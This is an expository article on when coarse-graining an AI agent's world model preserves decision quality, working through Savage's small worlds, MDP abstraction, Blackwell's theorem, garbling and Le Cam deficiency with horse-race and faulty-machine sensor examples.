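# When does coarse-graining an AI's world model preserve what matters for its decisions

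## What coarse-graining a world model is and what it can lose

A world model is an agent's internal account of which states the world can be in and how actions change them. The agent uses it to predict the results of each possible action, then picks an action. Coarse-graining simplifies the model by merging many detailed states into one coarse state. For instance, a heating controller that keeps one temperature per room treats an enormous number of arrangements of air molecules as the same. No agent can plan with every detail, so some simplification is necessary, but it can hide the difference between a good choice and a bad one. The problem is to determine when an agent that plans with the coarse model still chooses as well as it would have with the detailed one.

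Much of the vocabulary for choice under uncertainty comes from the American statistician L. J. Savage and his book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A state is a description of the world full enough to fix what each available action would bring about. An action, which Savage called an act, assigns a consequence to every state. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain this with a race between three horses, where the states are the possible winners and the acts are bets:

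| | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet 3 | $0 | $25 | $25 |

Utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants a consequence. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible consequences, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a bettor gives horses A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 of winning and, for simplicity, that each dollar is worth one unit of utility. Bet 1 then has an expected utility of 30, bet 2 of 20 and bet 3 of 17.5, so the bettor takes bet 1.

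A model's ontology is the set of states, objects or variables it uses. The bettor's ontology contains three possible winners and nothing about jockeys or the weather. A coarse-graining changes the ontology through a function that sends each detailed state to exactly one coarse state. This divides the detailed states into non-overlapping groups, called cells. If a statement is true in every state of a cell, it is also true of the coarse state. If it is true in some and false in others, the coarse state does not settle it, in the terms of *Cartesian Frames* (2021), a mathematical treatment of agents and possible worlds. For example, if "B wins" and "C wins" are merged into one cell, the coarse model still settles whether A lost, but no longer whether B won.

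A coarse-grained world model can still be very large. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) proposes to detect an AI's side effects by describing the world through a very long list of variables, and points out that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables give about a billion cells.

The decision loss of a coarse-graining is the best expected utility the agent could get with the detailed model, minus the expected utility it gets by choosing with the coarse one. Both expected utilities use the detailed model's probabilities.

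### Decisions that unfold over time

An agent that acts repeatedly needs a model of how one situation leads to the next, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a probability for each next state, a probability of starting in each state, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

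A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor, γ, is at least 0 and below 1, and it shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The value of a state under a policy π is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state on:

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γ V^π(s′)]

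Here T is the probability of moving to state s′ and R is the reward for the step. Value in an MDP corresponds to expected utility in a single choice.

Abel's example of a harmless merge is a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. If the hallway is a grid 5 squares wide and 20 long, a detailed model that records the agent's row and column has 100 states. Walking forward is the best move in every column, so the agent can merge each row into one state, leaving 20, with zero decision loss.

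### Three things a merge can lose

A small change to the hallway can spoil this. Suppose a hole opens in the left half of row seven. An agent in row six should now sidestep if it is on the left and walk straight on if it is on the right, but the merge kept only the row number, so the agent can't tell which to do.

A merge can also leave the agent unable to predict the next coarse state. This happens in the original hallway, without the hole, if only one row is merged and the others keep their full detail. When the agent steps forward out of the merged row, the square it lands on depends on its column, which the merged state omits. Abel notes that no Markov transition function on the coarse states can match every trajectory through the original hallway. (A Markov chain that stays Markov after a merge is called lumpable.) Worse prediction need not lead to worse choices, though. Here the agent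 loses nothing by the error, because forward is still the right direction from every square.

Finally, coarse-graining can lose the meaning of the utility function. Suppose the last row has two doors, one leading out and the other into a cupboard. The agent wants the exit, but its coarse model represents only "last row". The utility function assigned numbers to individual squares, which the coarse model no longer contains, so it is not obvious how much utility to assign to being in the last row.

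More drastic changes of model raise the same difficulty. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that aims to keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature in terms of how atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, its goal may not refer to anything in the new model. Researchers use the term "ontology identification" for the search for a goal's objects in an unfamiliar model.

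### Two acts that lead to the same cell

The loss of meaning is easy to miss, because a coarse model can predict every cell correctly and still give bad advice. Suppose a cell holds just two states, one worth 10 and the other worth 0. Act A and act B both lead to this cell for certain. Act A reaches the good state with probability 0.9 and act B with probability 0.1:

- A is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.
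- B is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.

The coarse model assigns one number to the cell, so it rates both acts equal whatever that number is. An agent that breaks the tie with a coin toss gets 5 on average, for a decision loss of 4. If it instead settles on B, the loss is 8.

Assigning the shared cell a different value does not help. Suppose the agent also has a safe act worth 6 that leads to a different cell. If it values the shared cell at 5, halfway between the two states, it takes the safe act and gets 3 less than it would have from A. If it values the cell at 9, which is right for A, then B (worth 1) looks as good as A and better than the safe act.

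Abel's way of building a coarse MDP has this feature. It gives each state a fixed weight within its cell, whatever action brought the agent there, and uses the weights to average rewards and transitions. He measures the resulting loss by the best policy expressible in the coarse states. By that measure, coarse-graining loses nothing in the two-act example, since "choose A" is expressible. But an agent planning with the coarse model has no reason to choose A. Abel says that a good expressible policy is necessary but not sufficient for learning to behave well.

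Writing out the expected utility of an act a shows what has gone wrong. The sum over detailed states s splits into a sum over cells c and an average inside each cell:

EU(a) = Σ_c P(c|a) × [ Σ_{s in c} P(s|c,a) u(s) ]

The term in square brackets serves as the utility of cell c in the coarse model. It is a proper utility for the cell only if it is the same for every act. This is guaranteed if utility is constant within each cell, because the mix of states inside then does not matter. It is also guaranteed if that mix, P(s|c,a), does not depend on the act, even when utility varies within the cell. Different mixes can also average to the same number by coincidence, but an agent should not rely on this.

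Small differences in utility within a cell are tolerable. If utilities within any one cell differ by at most ε, and the agent assigns each cell the midpoint of its range, then its utility estimate for each act is off by at most ε/2, so its decision loss is at most ε.

The condition on the mix is that the detailed state must be conditionally independent of the act, given the cell. Once the cell is known, learning the act must not change the probabilities of the detailed states. Information theory can measure how far this condition fails. The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about it, measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between two variables is the average amount by which learning one reduces the entropy of the other.

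If a coin toss picks between A and B, the two states in the cell are equally likely and the entropy is 1 bit. Learning which act the coin picked lowers the entropy to about 0.47 bits. The mutual information between the act and the state is therefore about 0.53 bits, and the coarse model loses all of it. But mutual information is a poor guide to how much the agent can lose. If the utilities are 10 and 9.99 instead of 10 and 0, the mutual information stays the same, while the most the agent can lose falls from 8 to 0.008.

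An agent could also assign the cell a different utility for each act, 9 under A and 1 under B. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) rely on this kind of assignment in *Risk writ large* when they call expected utility theory "partition invariant". They mean that if we lump outcomes together and give each lump the weighted average of the utilities in it, the evaluation of the gamble does not change. This is correct, but it defeats much of the purpose of coarse-graining, because the agent needs the detailed probabilities to compute the averages, and the cell no longer has a utility that is independent of the act.

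It also works only for agents that maximise expected utility. Thoma and Weisberg criticise risk-weighted expected utility, a rival theory from the philosopher Lara Buchak that lets a cautious agent give less weight to its chances of doing better. They take a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 and merge the two lower outcomes, valuing the merged outcome by the theory's own rule. The gamble's rating drops from 5/9 to 4/9, although the gamble itself hasn't changed.

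### Savage's small worlds

Savage stated an early version of this problem. Taken literally, his theory requires a person to list every possible state of the world and every policy for the rest of life, then choose one policy now. He called this "utterly ridiculous" (quoted in French 2015, *Cynefin*) and thought it beyond human power even for a picnic or a game of chess. People instead use a "small world", a simplified decision problem in which each state stands for a set of states in some larger world, and so on up to a "grand world" that leaves out nothing of concern. He worried that a choice that is right in the small world might be wrong in the grand one. A consequence that looks final in the small world, such as a safe million dollars, is another gamble in a larger one, because illness, a lawsuit or a market crash could follow. Savage could give no criterion for picking small worlds and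 suspected that it came down to judgement and experience.

Later writers disagree about how serious this problem is. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) attributes to Savage the view that whatever the model leaves out is already implicit in the person's preferences, so adding it to the model could not change the choice. The paper rejects this view, holding that people do change their minds when detail is added, and it handles such changes by enlarging the model over time. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reads Savage as restricting his theory to worlds small enough for the agent to examine every possibility in advance.

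Bordley and Hazen (1992), in *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations*, find that Savage's axioms make it optimal to maximise expected utility inside a small world only if its lotteries are probabilistically independent of those in other small worlds. Suppose an ice-cream seller can bet $100 on a hot summer or on a cold one. Winning either bet has the same small-world consequence, "$100 richer". But the seller has probably had a worse year if the summer was cold, and so needs the money more. As in the two-act example, the cell hides a detail, which here is the seller's income.

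### Preserved for which decisions

Whether a merge is safe also depends on what the agent will have to decide. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when a limited picture of the world is adequate for one given decision, a modest requirement. In the horse race, a bettor choosing between bets 1 and 3 can merge "B wins" with "C wins", because each bet pays the same whether B or C wins. More generally, an agent choosing among a acts with c possible consequences needs to distinguish at most c^a states, according to *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, because states that give the same consequence for every act are interchangeable. With two bets and three payoffs, there are at most nine such states, and only two of them occur in this race.

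The same merge is safe for every choice among bets that pay equally on B and C. There are infinitely many such choices, and the bettor does not need to know in advance which will come up. But the merge is not safe for bet 2, which pays on B alone, because the coarse model gives a probability of 0.7 that B or C wins without specifying how the 0.7 is divided between them.

If every horse has some chance of winning, a model of the race that is safe for every decision can't merge any of the horses, because someone could offer a bet on one against another. Merging observations can be safe even when merging the states the agent cares about is not. For example, a person who has seen ten tosses of a bent coin can remember the number of heads, forget their order, and choose just as well in any decision that depends only on how bent the coin is. Blackwell's theorem gives the general condition under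 which one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision.

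## Comparing two sensors on a faulty machine

An operator must decide whether to run a machine. The machine is either sound or faulty and either hot or cold, and the four combinations are equally likely. Running it has a utility of 1 if it is sound and −2 if it is faulty, whether it is hot or cold. Stopping it has a utility of 0. An operator who knows nothing more should stop it, since running it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5.

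Suppose the operator can install one sensor. A soundness sensor shows whether the machine is sound, so the operator runs the machine only when it is sound and gets 0.5 on average. With a temperature sensor, the chance of a fault is one half whatever the reading, so the operator always stops the machine and gets 0. The value of a sensor is the best expected utility with it minus the best without it. The best without either sensor is 0, so the soundness sensor has a value of 0.5 and the temperature sensor has none.

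Yet both reports carry the same amount of information, since each reduces the entropy of the four equally likely states from 2 bits to 1 bit.

A different decision reverses the ranking. If leaving the cooling off yields 1 when the machine is cold and −2 when it is hot, and switching it on yields 0, the temperature report is worth 0.5 and the soundness report is worth 0. Each sensor merges the four states into two cells, and an operator who saw the exact state would get 0.5 in either decision. Keeping only the soundness report therefore has a decision loss of 0 for the choice about running the machine and 0.5 for the choice about cooling it. Blackwell's theorem concerns the pairs of signals for which no such reversal can occur.

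### Garbling a report

Real sensors make mistakes. Suppose the soundness sensor errs 10% of the time, whatever the state of the machine. Its channel, the table of probabilities of each signal given each state, looks like this (temperature makes no difference to it, so the table leaves it out):

| | Machine sound | Machine faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Report "sound" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Report "faulty" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

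The report "sound" occurs half the time, and the machine is then sound with probability 0.9. Running the machine after this report yields 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average, so the report is worth 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

Suppose the operator sees only a logbook, and the clerk who copies the sensor's report into it makes an error 10% of the time. The logbook is right if the sensor and the clerk are both right or both wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The logbook is then worth 0.5 × (0.82 − 2 × 0.18) = 0.23.

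The clerk has garbled the report. Garbling a signal means adding noise to it, or merging its values, without looking at the state again. A clerk who looked at the machine while copying could correct the sensor's mistakes, and that would not be garbling. Adding noise to the state before the sensor reads it is not garbling either, and it can make the signal more useful.

In matrix form, a channel is a stochastic matrix: its entries are at least 0 and each column adds up to 1. If K is the sensor's channel and G is the clerk's, the logbook's channel is the product GK:

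(GK)(x|s) = Σ_y G(x|y) K(y|s)

Here s is the state, y the sensor's report and x the entry in the logbook.

These figures assume that the operator knows how often the sensor errs. A signal is then never worth less than 0, because the operator can ignore it. But a signal can do harm if the operator doesn't know the error rate. For example, if a fault cost 20 instead of 2, an operator who took the 10% sensor at face value would get 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = −0.55, which is worse than never running the machine.

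### Blackwell's theorem

Take two channels K and L for the same set of states. Blackwell's theorem, as Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, present it, is that two conditions are equivalent:

- L is a garbling of K, so that L = GK for some stochastic matrix G.
- For every utility function and every probability distribution over the states, an agent that makes the best use of K gets at least as much expected utility as one that makes the best use of L.

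When these conditions hold, K ranks at least as high as L in the Blackwell order. The first condition does not involve utilities, so one calculation compares the two for infinitely many decisions.

One direction is easy to prove. Suppose L = GK, and let d be the best rule for choosing an action from L's signals. An agent with K can apply G to its own signal, using a random device, and feed the result to d. In each state it then takes each action with the same probability as the agent with L. In symbols, with p(s) for the probability of state s:

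Σ_s p(s) Σ_x L(x|s) u(d(x), s) = Σ_s p(s) Σ_y K(y|s) Σ_x G(x|y) u(d(x), s)

The left side is the best an agent can do with L. The right side is something an agent can do with K, so the best it can do with K is at least as good.

The converse takes more work. Suppose L is not a garbling of K. Then some decision must favour L, and the proof has to produce one. Let the available actions be L's own signals, so that an agent with L can simply take the action its signal names. The table of its action probabilities in each state is then L itself. An agent with K can achieve exactly the tables GK, one for each possible G. These form a closed convex set, because tossing a coin between two garblings gives another garbling, and L lies outside it. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result in geometry, there is a number v(x,s) for each action and state such that

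Σ v(x,s) L(x|s) > Σ v(x,s) (GK)(x|s) for every G.

Dividing each v(x,s) by the probability of state s gives a utility function. Under this utility function, the left side is the agent's expected utility with L, and no agent with K can match it. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) proves the theorem with a similar argument.

*Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) uses a zero-sum game instead. One player chooses a decision, and the other tries to choose a garbling of K that does as well as L in that decision. If for every decision some garbling does as well as L, then in equilibrium a single garbling does as well as L in all of them, and it must reproduce L exactly. This is the surprising part of the theorem, because the second condition doesn't seem to require one garbling to work for every decision.

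The statistician David Blackwell at first proved only part of this. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell 1951) took the idea of ranking by usefulness from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, and proved the easy direction and, for two states only, the converse. Sherman and Stein then proved the converse for any signals with finitely many values. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell 1953) credits them and gives a new proof without that restriction.

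### Checking whether one signal outranks another

*On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) turns the search for a garbling into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve, so there is no need to test every utility function. The unknowns are the entries of G, which must be at least 0 and add up to 1 in each column. The program finds the G that minimises the total mismatch between GK and L, weighting each state by its probability. If every state has nonzero probability, a minimum of zero means that L is a garbling of K, and the G found turns K into L. If the minimum is above zero, no garbling exists.

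One can do this by hand for the logbook. Recovering the sensor's report from the logbook would take a G with entries of 1.125 and −0.125, which are not probabilities. So the sensor outranks the logbook, but not the reverse.

Blackwell gave an even simpler test for yes-or-no signals about two states. It starts from even odds and calculates the probability that the machine is sound after each of a signal's two possible reports. One signal outranks another if and only if the interval between its two probabilities contains the other's. The sensor's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, and the logbook's are 0.18 and 0.82, so the sensor ranks higher.

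Bertschinger and Rauh (2013) show in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* that it is also enough to check one probability distribution over the states, provided it gives every state a positive probability. This is because changing the probabilities has the same effect as changing the utilities. Suppose the machine is sound with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5. An operator can keep the even odds and multiply the utilities in sound states by 0.75/0.5 and those in faulty states by 0.25/0.5. Running the machine then has utility 1.5 if it is sound and −1 if it is faulty, and every strategy has the same expected utility as it does with probability 0.75 and the original utilities.

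It is not enough to check decisions with only two actions, at least when there are three or more states. Bertschinger and Rauh give an example that fits a machine with three parts, exactly one of them broken. One sensor names the broken part half the time and shows nothing the other half. A rival sensor always names one of the two working parts, chosen at random. In every decision between two actions, the sensor that names the broken part is at least as good. But suppose the operator must rely on one of the three parts, gaining 1 if it works and losing 5 if it is the broken one. The rival sensor always points to a safe choice, so it yields 1. With equal chances for each part, the other sensor yields 1 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average of 0. (The paper prints −2, apparently a slip, but the ranking in this decision is the same.)

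### Summaries without noise, and pairs with no ranking

The theorem becomes very simple for coarse-grainings, where the signal gives the state's cell without noise. Suppose one such signal is a garbling of another. Two states in the same cell of the better signal produce the same report, so they also produce the same garbled report and share a cell of the worse signal. Each cell of the better partition therefore lies inside a cell of the worse one, which means the better partition refines the worse. Conversely, if one partition refines another, merging the finer partition's cells to form the coarser one is a garbling.

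For summaries without noise, then, the Blackwell order is the same as refinement. The machine's exact state refines both the soundness report and the temperature report, but neither report refines the other, so the order does not rank them. Unranked pairs like this are typical. There are 15 ways to divide four states into cells, from merging none to merging all. Refinement ranks 45 of the 105 pairs of these divisions and leaves 60 unranked.

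Noisy signals can also be written as partitions. The economists Green and Stokey describe an information structure either as a set of signal probabilities for each state or as a partition of a larger set. For the 10% sensor, each element of the larger set could specify whether the machine is sound and whether the sensor has erred. The report "sound" is then the cell containing "sound, no error" and "faulty, error". But refinement of these larger partitions is stricter than the Blackwell order. Suppose a separate sensor errs 18% of the time, independently of the 10% sensor. Neither partition refines the other, but the 10% sensor still ranks higher in the Blackwell order, which depends only on each sensor's own table of signal probabilities.

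For the same reason, a sensor that ranks equal to or below another in the Blackwell order can still be useful alongside it. Two sensors that each err 10% of the time, independently, rank equally. An operator who reads both and runs the machine only if both report "sound" has an expected payoff of 0.395, compared with 0.35 from reading one.

Two sensors can also have no ranking when they measure the same thing. Rauh and colleagues describe a pair of channels that each transmit one state perfectly and the other with 10% noise. On the machine, a strict sensor would never pass a faulty machine but would fail a sound one 10% of the time. A lenient sensor would never fail a sound machine but would pass a faulty one 10% of the time. The last column below swaps the stakes, so that running pays 2 if the machine is sound and −1 if it is faulty:

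| Sensor | Probability of soundness after each report | Worth when running pays 1 or −2 | Worth when running pays 2 or −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.09 or 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Lenient | 0 or 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The strict sensor is better when faults are expensive and the lenient one when stopping is.

An agent that faces many decisions could keep two unranked signals and consult one of them once it knows the decision. Wang shows that this is at least as good as having a third signal in every decision exactly when some lottery over the two signals outranks the third in the Blackwell order. The lottery picks one of the two with fixed odds and reveals which one it picked. On the machine, a fair lottery between soundness and temperature is worth 0.25 for both running and cooling. An operator who picks a sensor after learning the decision gets 0.5 for both.

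Another response is to compare the sensors' usefulness in only some decisions. The Lehmann order, for example, covers only decisions in which the states lie on a scale and higher states favour higher actions, such as ordering more stock when demand is stronger. It therefore ranks more pairs of sensors than Blackwell's order does. Blackwell's order has two equivalent descriptions: one by usefulness in a class of decisions, and one by a fixed set of ways in which new information can change beliefs. Yang and Yang (2026) prove in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* that, for agents who update by Bayes' rule, no strictly weaker order, including Lehmann's, has both.

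### Bits and usefulness

Garbling can never increase mutual information, so a signal that ranks higher in the Blackwell order carries at least as many bits about the state. But a signal that carries more bits does not always rank higher. The temperature report carries a full bit but is worth nothing to an operator deciding whether to run the machine, while the 10% soundness sensor carries only about 0.53 bits and is worth 0.35. The strict and lenient sensors carry the same amount, about 0.76 bits each, and which of them is better depends on the stakes.

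Rauh and colleagues point out that one channel can carry at least as many bits as another under every distribution of the states and still be less useful for some decision. Comparing the sensors' bits under more distributions therefore can't show that one is at least as useful as the other for every decision.

Bits do measure usefulness in one decision. Suppose a forecaster must report a probability for each state and receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability reported for the true state. van Rooyen shows that a signal lowers the expected penalty by exactly its mutual information with the state. Unlike the operator, this forecaster cares about every state equally. A summary chosen to preserve bits is therefore chosen for forecasting and may suit other decisions poorly.

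### Sufficient summaries

An agent's full observation y and its summary f(y) can be compared in the same way as two signals. The summary is a garbling of the observation, so it can't be more useful. The two are equally useful for every utility function exactly when the observation is also a garbling of the summary. An agent with only the summary could then use a random device to produce a substitute observation with the right probabilities in every state. This is van Rooyen's definition of sufficiency.

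An equivalent definition is easier to apply: a summary is sufficient if it leaves the probabilities of the states the same as the full observation does, so that P(s|y) = P(s|f(y)) for every observation y. The expected utility of an action a after observing y is then

Σ_s P(s|y) u(a,s) = Σ_s P(s|f(y)) u(a,s).

The right side depends only on the summary. For any utility function, the best action after seeing the summary is therefore also a best action after seeing everything, so the decision loss is zero.

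Suppose the operator takes three readings from the 10% sensor, with independent errors. There are eight possible sequences. Each reading of "sound" multiplies the odds that the machine is sound by 9, and each reading of "faulty" divides them by 9, so the order of the readings does not matter. The number of "sound" readings is a sufficient summary with only four values:

| "Sound" readings | Odds that the machine is sound |
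|---|---|
| 3 | 729 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 9 |
| 0 | 1 to 729 |

To produce a substitute sequence from a count of two, the agent picks at random which of the three readings was "faulty".

Sufficiency is relative to a set of states. If the operator also wrote down the temperature at each reading, the count would still be sufficient for decisions about soundness but not about cooling. A sufficient summary may also have to be nearly as large as the observation.

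### When there is only one decision to make

If the agent knows its utility function in advance, it can often keep much less information. A summary then has zero decision loss if and only if, in each of its cells, one action is best for every observation in the cell. An agent with only the summary has to take the same action throughout a cell, so it loses utility at each observation where another action would have been better. Gains at other observations can't offset these losses, because no action can do better than the best one for that observation.

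With the original payoffs, running the machine is best when the odds of soundness are better than 2 to 1. The operator should therefore run it after two or three "sound" readings and stop after none or one. The majority verdict, a summary with two values, leads to the same choice as the full readings. It is not a sufficient statistic, because it merges odds of 9 to 1 with odds of 729 to 1, but running the machine is best at both. The majority verdict also leads to the best choice for any other cost of a fault between 1/9 and 9.

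If running a faulty machine loses 20, the operator should run the machine only after three "sound" readings, which gives an expected utility of 0.3545. An operator who sees only the majority verdict should still run the machine when the verdict is favourable, because the odds that the machine is sound in the merged cell are about 35 to 1. This gives an expected utility of 0.206, so the decision loss is about 0.15. The entire loss comes from sequences with exactly two "sound" readings, after which the operator should not have run the machine.

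### Signals that are almost good enough

The Blackwell order is very demanding with three or more states. Suppose a machine can be sound, worn or faulty, and an alarm goes off with probability 0, 0.5 and 1 in these states. By an argument of Blackwell's, this alarm outranks only those yes-or-no signals whose probability in the worn state is exactly halfway between their probabilities in the other two states. A second alarm that goes off with probability 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52 is almost pure noise, but 0.50 is not halfway between 0.49 and 0.52. The order therefore does not rank the first alarm above it, and the noisy alarm is more useful for at least one decision.

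It cannot favour it by much, however. The statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced a measure, deficiency, that puts a number on how much. The deficiency of channel K relative to channel L is the error that remains when an agent with K imitates L as well as it can:

δ(K, L) = min_G max_s ½ Σ_x |(GK)(x|s) − L(x|s)|

For each state, the half-sum is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two channels give to the same set of signals. The formula takes the largest of these distances over all states, then chooses the garbling G that makes it as small as possible. A deficiency of zero means that L is a garbling of K. *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016) interprets the resulting distance between two models as how much is lost in reconstructing each from the other.

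In the alarm example, an agent that hears the first alarm can imitate the second by reporting "alarm" with probability 0.5175 when the first goes off and 0.4875 when it does not. The agent then reports "alarm" with probability 0.4875, 0.5025 and 0.5175 in the three states. Each differs from the second alarm's probability by 0.0025, which is the deficiency.

Wang proves that the deficiency equals the largest possible loss from having K instead of L, over all decisions with utilities between 0 and 1 and all probability distributions over the states. For other utilities one multiplies by the range:

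decision loss ≤ δ(K, L) × (highest utility − lowest utility)

The machine's payoffs run from −2 to 1, so their range is 3. The last column below gives the actual loss when the decision is whether to run it:

| Signal given up | Signal used instead | Deficiency | Bound on the loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect soundness report | 10% sensor | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 10% sensor | Logbook | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
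| Perfect soundness report | Temperature report | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The actual losses are smaller because the bound must cover the worst decision with this range of payoffs. An operator who earned 3 for correctly saying whether the machine is sound, and 0 otherwise, would lose exactly 0.30 by switching from the perfect report to the 10% sensor.

In Le Cam's definition, a summary is approximately sufficient if its deficiency relative to the full observation is small. The majority verdict on three readings qualifies, since an agent can imitate the full count from it with an error of at most 0.02 in either state. So in any decision about soundness, an agent that keeps only the majority verdict loses at most 2% of the range of its utilities. This bound is reassuring when the range is modest, but with a fault cost of 20 the range is 21 and the bound is 0.42, which is more than the operator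 could expect to earn even with the full count.

### Why two signals may have no best common summary

A lattice is an order in which any two items have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. For two signals, the least upper bound would be a signal that outranks both and that every other signal outranking both also outranks. The greatest lower bound would be a garbling of both that outranks every other garbling of both.

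The soundness and temperature reports have both a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Any signal that can replace either report must reveal the exact state, so the exact state is the least upper bound. A signal below both must be a garbling of each report, so it can't depend on temperature or soundness and carries no information. The greatest lower bound is therefore an uninformative signal. Any two coarse-grainings without noise have both bounds, and so do any two noisy signals about two states. Bertschinger and Rauh prove that with three or more states, two noisy signals need not have either.

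Their example for lower bounds again fits a machine with exactly one broken part, A, B or C. Each of two sensors shows 1, 2 or 3, with these probabilities:

| Broken part | Left sensor shows 1, 2, 3 | Right sensor shows 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| B | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |
| C | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 |

An operator with the left sensor can build an alarm for part A that always goes off when the sensor shows 2 and goes off half the time when it shows 1. This alarm goes off with probability 5/6 if A is broken and 1/3 if B or C is. An operator with the right sensor can build an alarm with the same probabilities by setting it off always at 1 and half the time at 2. The tables are symmetric, so both operators can also build separate alarms for B and C.

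A greatest lower bound would have to be a garbling of both sensors and still yield all three alarms. Bertschinger and Rauh prove that no signal can do both. They consider all the yes-or-no signals that an operator could build from a given signal, and represent each as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of "yes" in the three states. For any one signal, these points fill a solid whose faces are all symmetric about their centres. The points common to both sensors' solids form a solid with triangular faces, which no single signal can produce.

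Two operators with different sensors therefore have no best common summary to agree on. The alarm for A suits them if their decisions depend on part A, and the alarm for B if they depend on part B, but no summary available to both can replace all three alarms.

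## A case where a coarser signal leads to better choices

Blurring the state before a sensor reads it can make the sensor's report more useful, although garbling the report itself never does. Rauh and colleagues found that this can happen even when the blurring is an ordinary coarse-graining. In their main example, one signal depends only on which cell the state is in, while another also helps distinguish states within a cell. Both give the same evidence about the cell, but the first leads to better choices.

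The example fits a machine that is sound (state 0), has a loose belt (state 1) or has a cracked shaft (state 2). The coarse-graining f merges the first two states into one cell, "shaft intact". The operator can install one of two alarms, a shaft alarm (the signal X1) or a fault alarm (X2). This is the joint distribution:

| Machine, S | Cell, f(S) | Shaft alarm, X1 | Fault alarm, X2 | Probability |
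|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Intact | Silent | Silent | 1/4 |
| Sound | Intact | Sounds | Silent | 1/8 |
| Loose belt | Intact | Silent | Sounds | 1/4 |
| Loose belt | Intact | Sounds | Silent | 1/8 |
| Cracked shaft | Cracked | Sounds | Sounds | 1/4 |

The machine is therefore sound with probability 3/8, has a loose belt with probability 3/8 and has a cracked shaft with probability 1/4. Dividing each row by the probability of its state gives the two channels:

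| Probability that the alarm sounds | Sound | Loose belt | Cracked shaft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaft alarm | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Fault alarm | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

The shaft alarm depends on the state only through f(S), because a loose belt doesn't affect it. The fault alarm never goes off when the machine has no fault, and it usually goes off when the belt is loose.

However, the two alarms provide the same evidence about the shaft. Both always sound when the shaft is cracked. When the shaft is intact, the machine is equally likely to have no fault or a loose belt, so the fault alarm sounds with probability ½ × 0 + ½ × 2/3 = 1/3, the same as the shaft alarm.

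### Choosing between two repairs

Suppose the operator has time for one repair, which has a utility of 1 if it fixes the fault and 0 otherwise:

| | Sound | Loose belt | Cracked shaft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten the belt | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Replace the shaft | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next table gives the probabilities of the states after each report, and the best repair:

| Report | Sound | Loose belt | Cracked shaft | Best repair | Expected utility |
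|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaft alarm silent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Tighten the belt | 1/2 |
| Shaft alarm sounds | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Replace the shaft | 1/2 |
| Fault alarm silent | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | Tighten the belt | 1/4 |
| Fault alarm sounds | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Either | 1/2 |

Each alarm sounds half the time, so the shaft alarm yields 1/2 on average and the fault alarm yields 3/8. An operator with no alarm would tighten the belt and also get 3/8. The fault alarm therefore doesn't improve this decision, because tightening the belt is a best choice whether or not the alarm sounds.

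Yet the fault alarm carries about 0.66 bits about the state of the machine, and the shaft alarm only about 0.31. (The paper misprints one entropy behind this comparison, giving about 0.415 bits where the correct figure is 0.811, but the fault alarm carries more bits either way.)

The two alarms differ in usefulness because their false alarms about the shaft occur in different situations. Both raise these false alarms equally often, but the fault alarm raises them only when the belt is loose, and replacing the shaft then leaves the belt loose. Half of the shaft alarm's false alarms occur on sound machines, where neither repair achieves anything and replacing the shaft does no harm. If the operator replaces the shaft whenever the alarm sounds and tightens the belt otherwise, a loose belt gets tightened two thirds of the time with the shaft alarm and one third of the time with the fault alarm.

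The fault alarm's extra bits are mostly about whether the machine is sound, which doesn't matter for choosing a repair but would matter in a different decision. Suppose the operator could start production instead of tightening the belt, and starting production scores 1 if the machine is sound and 0 otherwise. The fault alarm then yields 5/8, as much as seeing the exact state, while the shaft alarm still yields 1/2.

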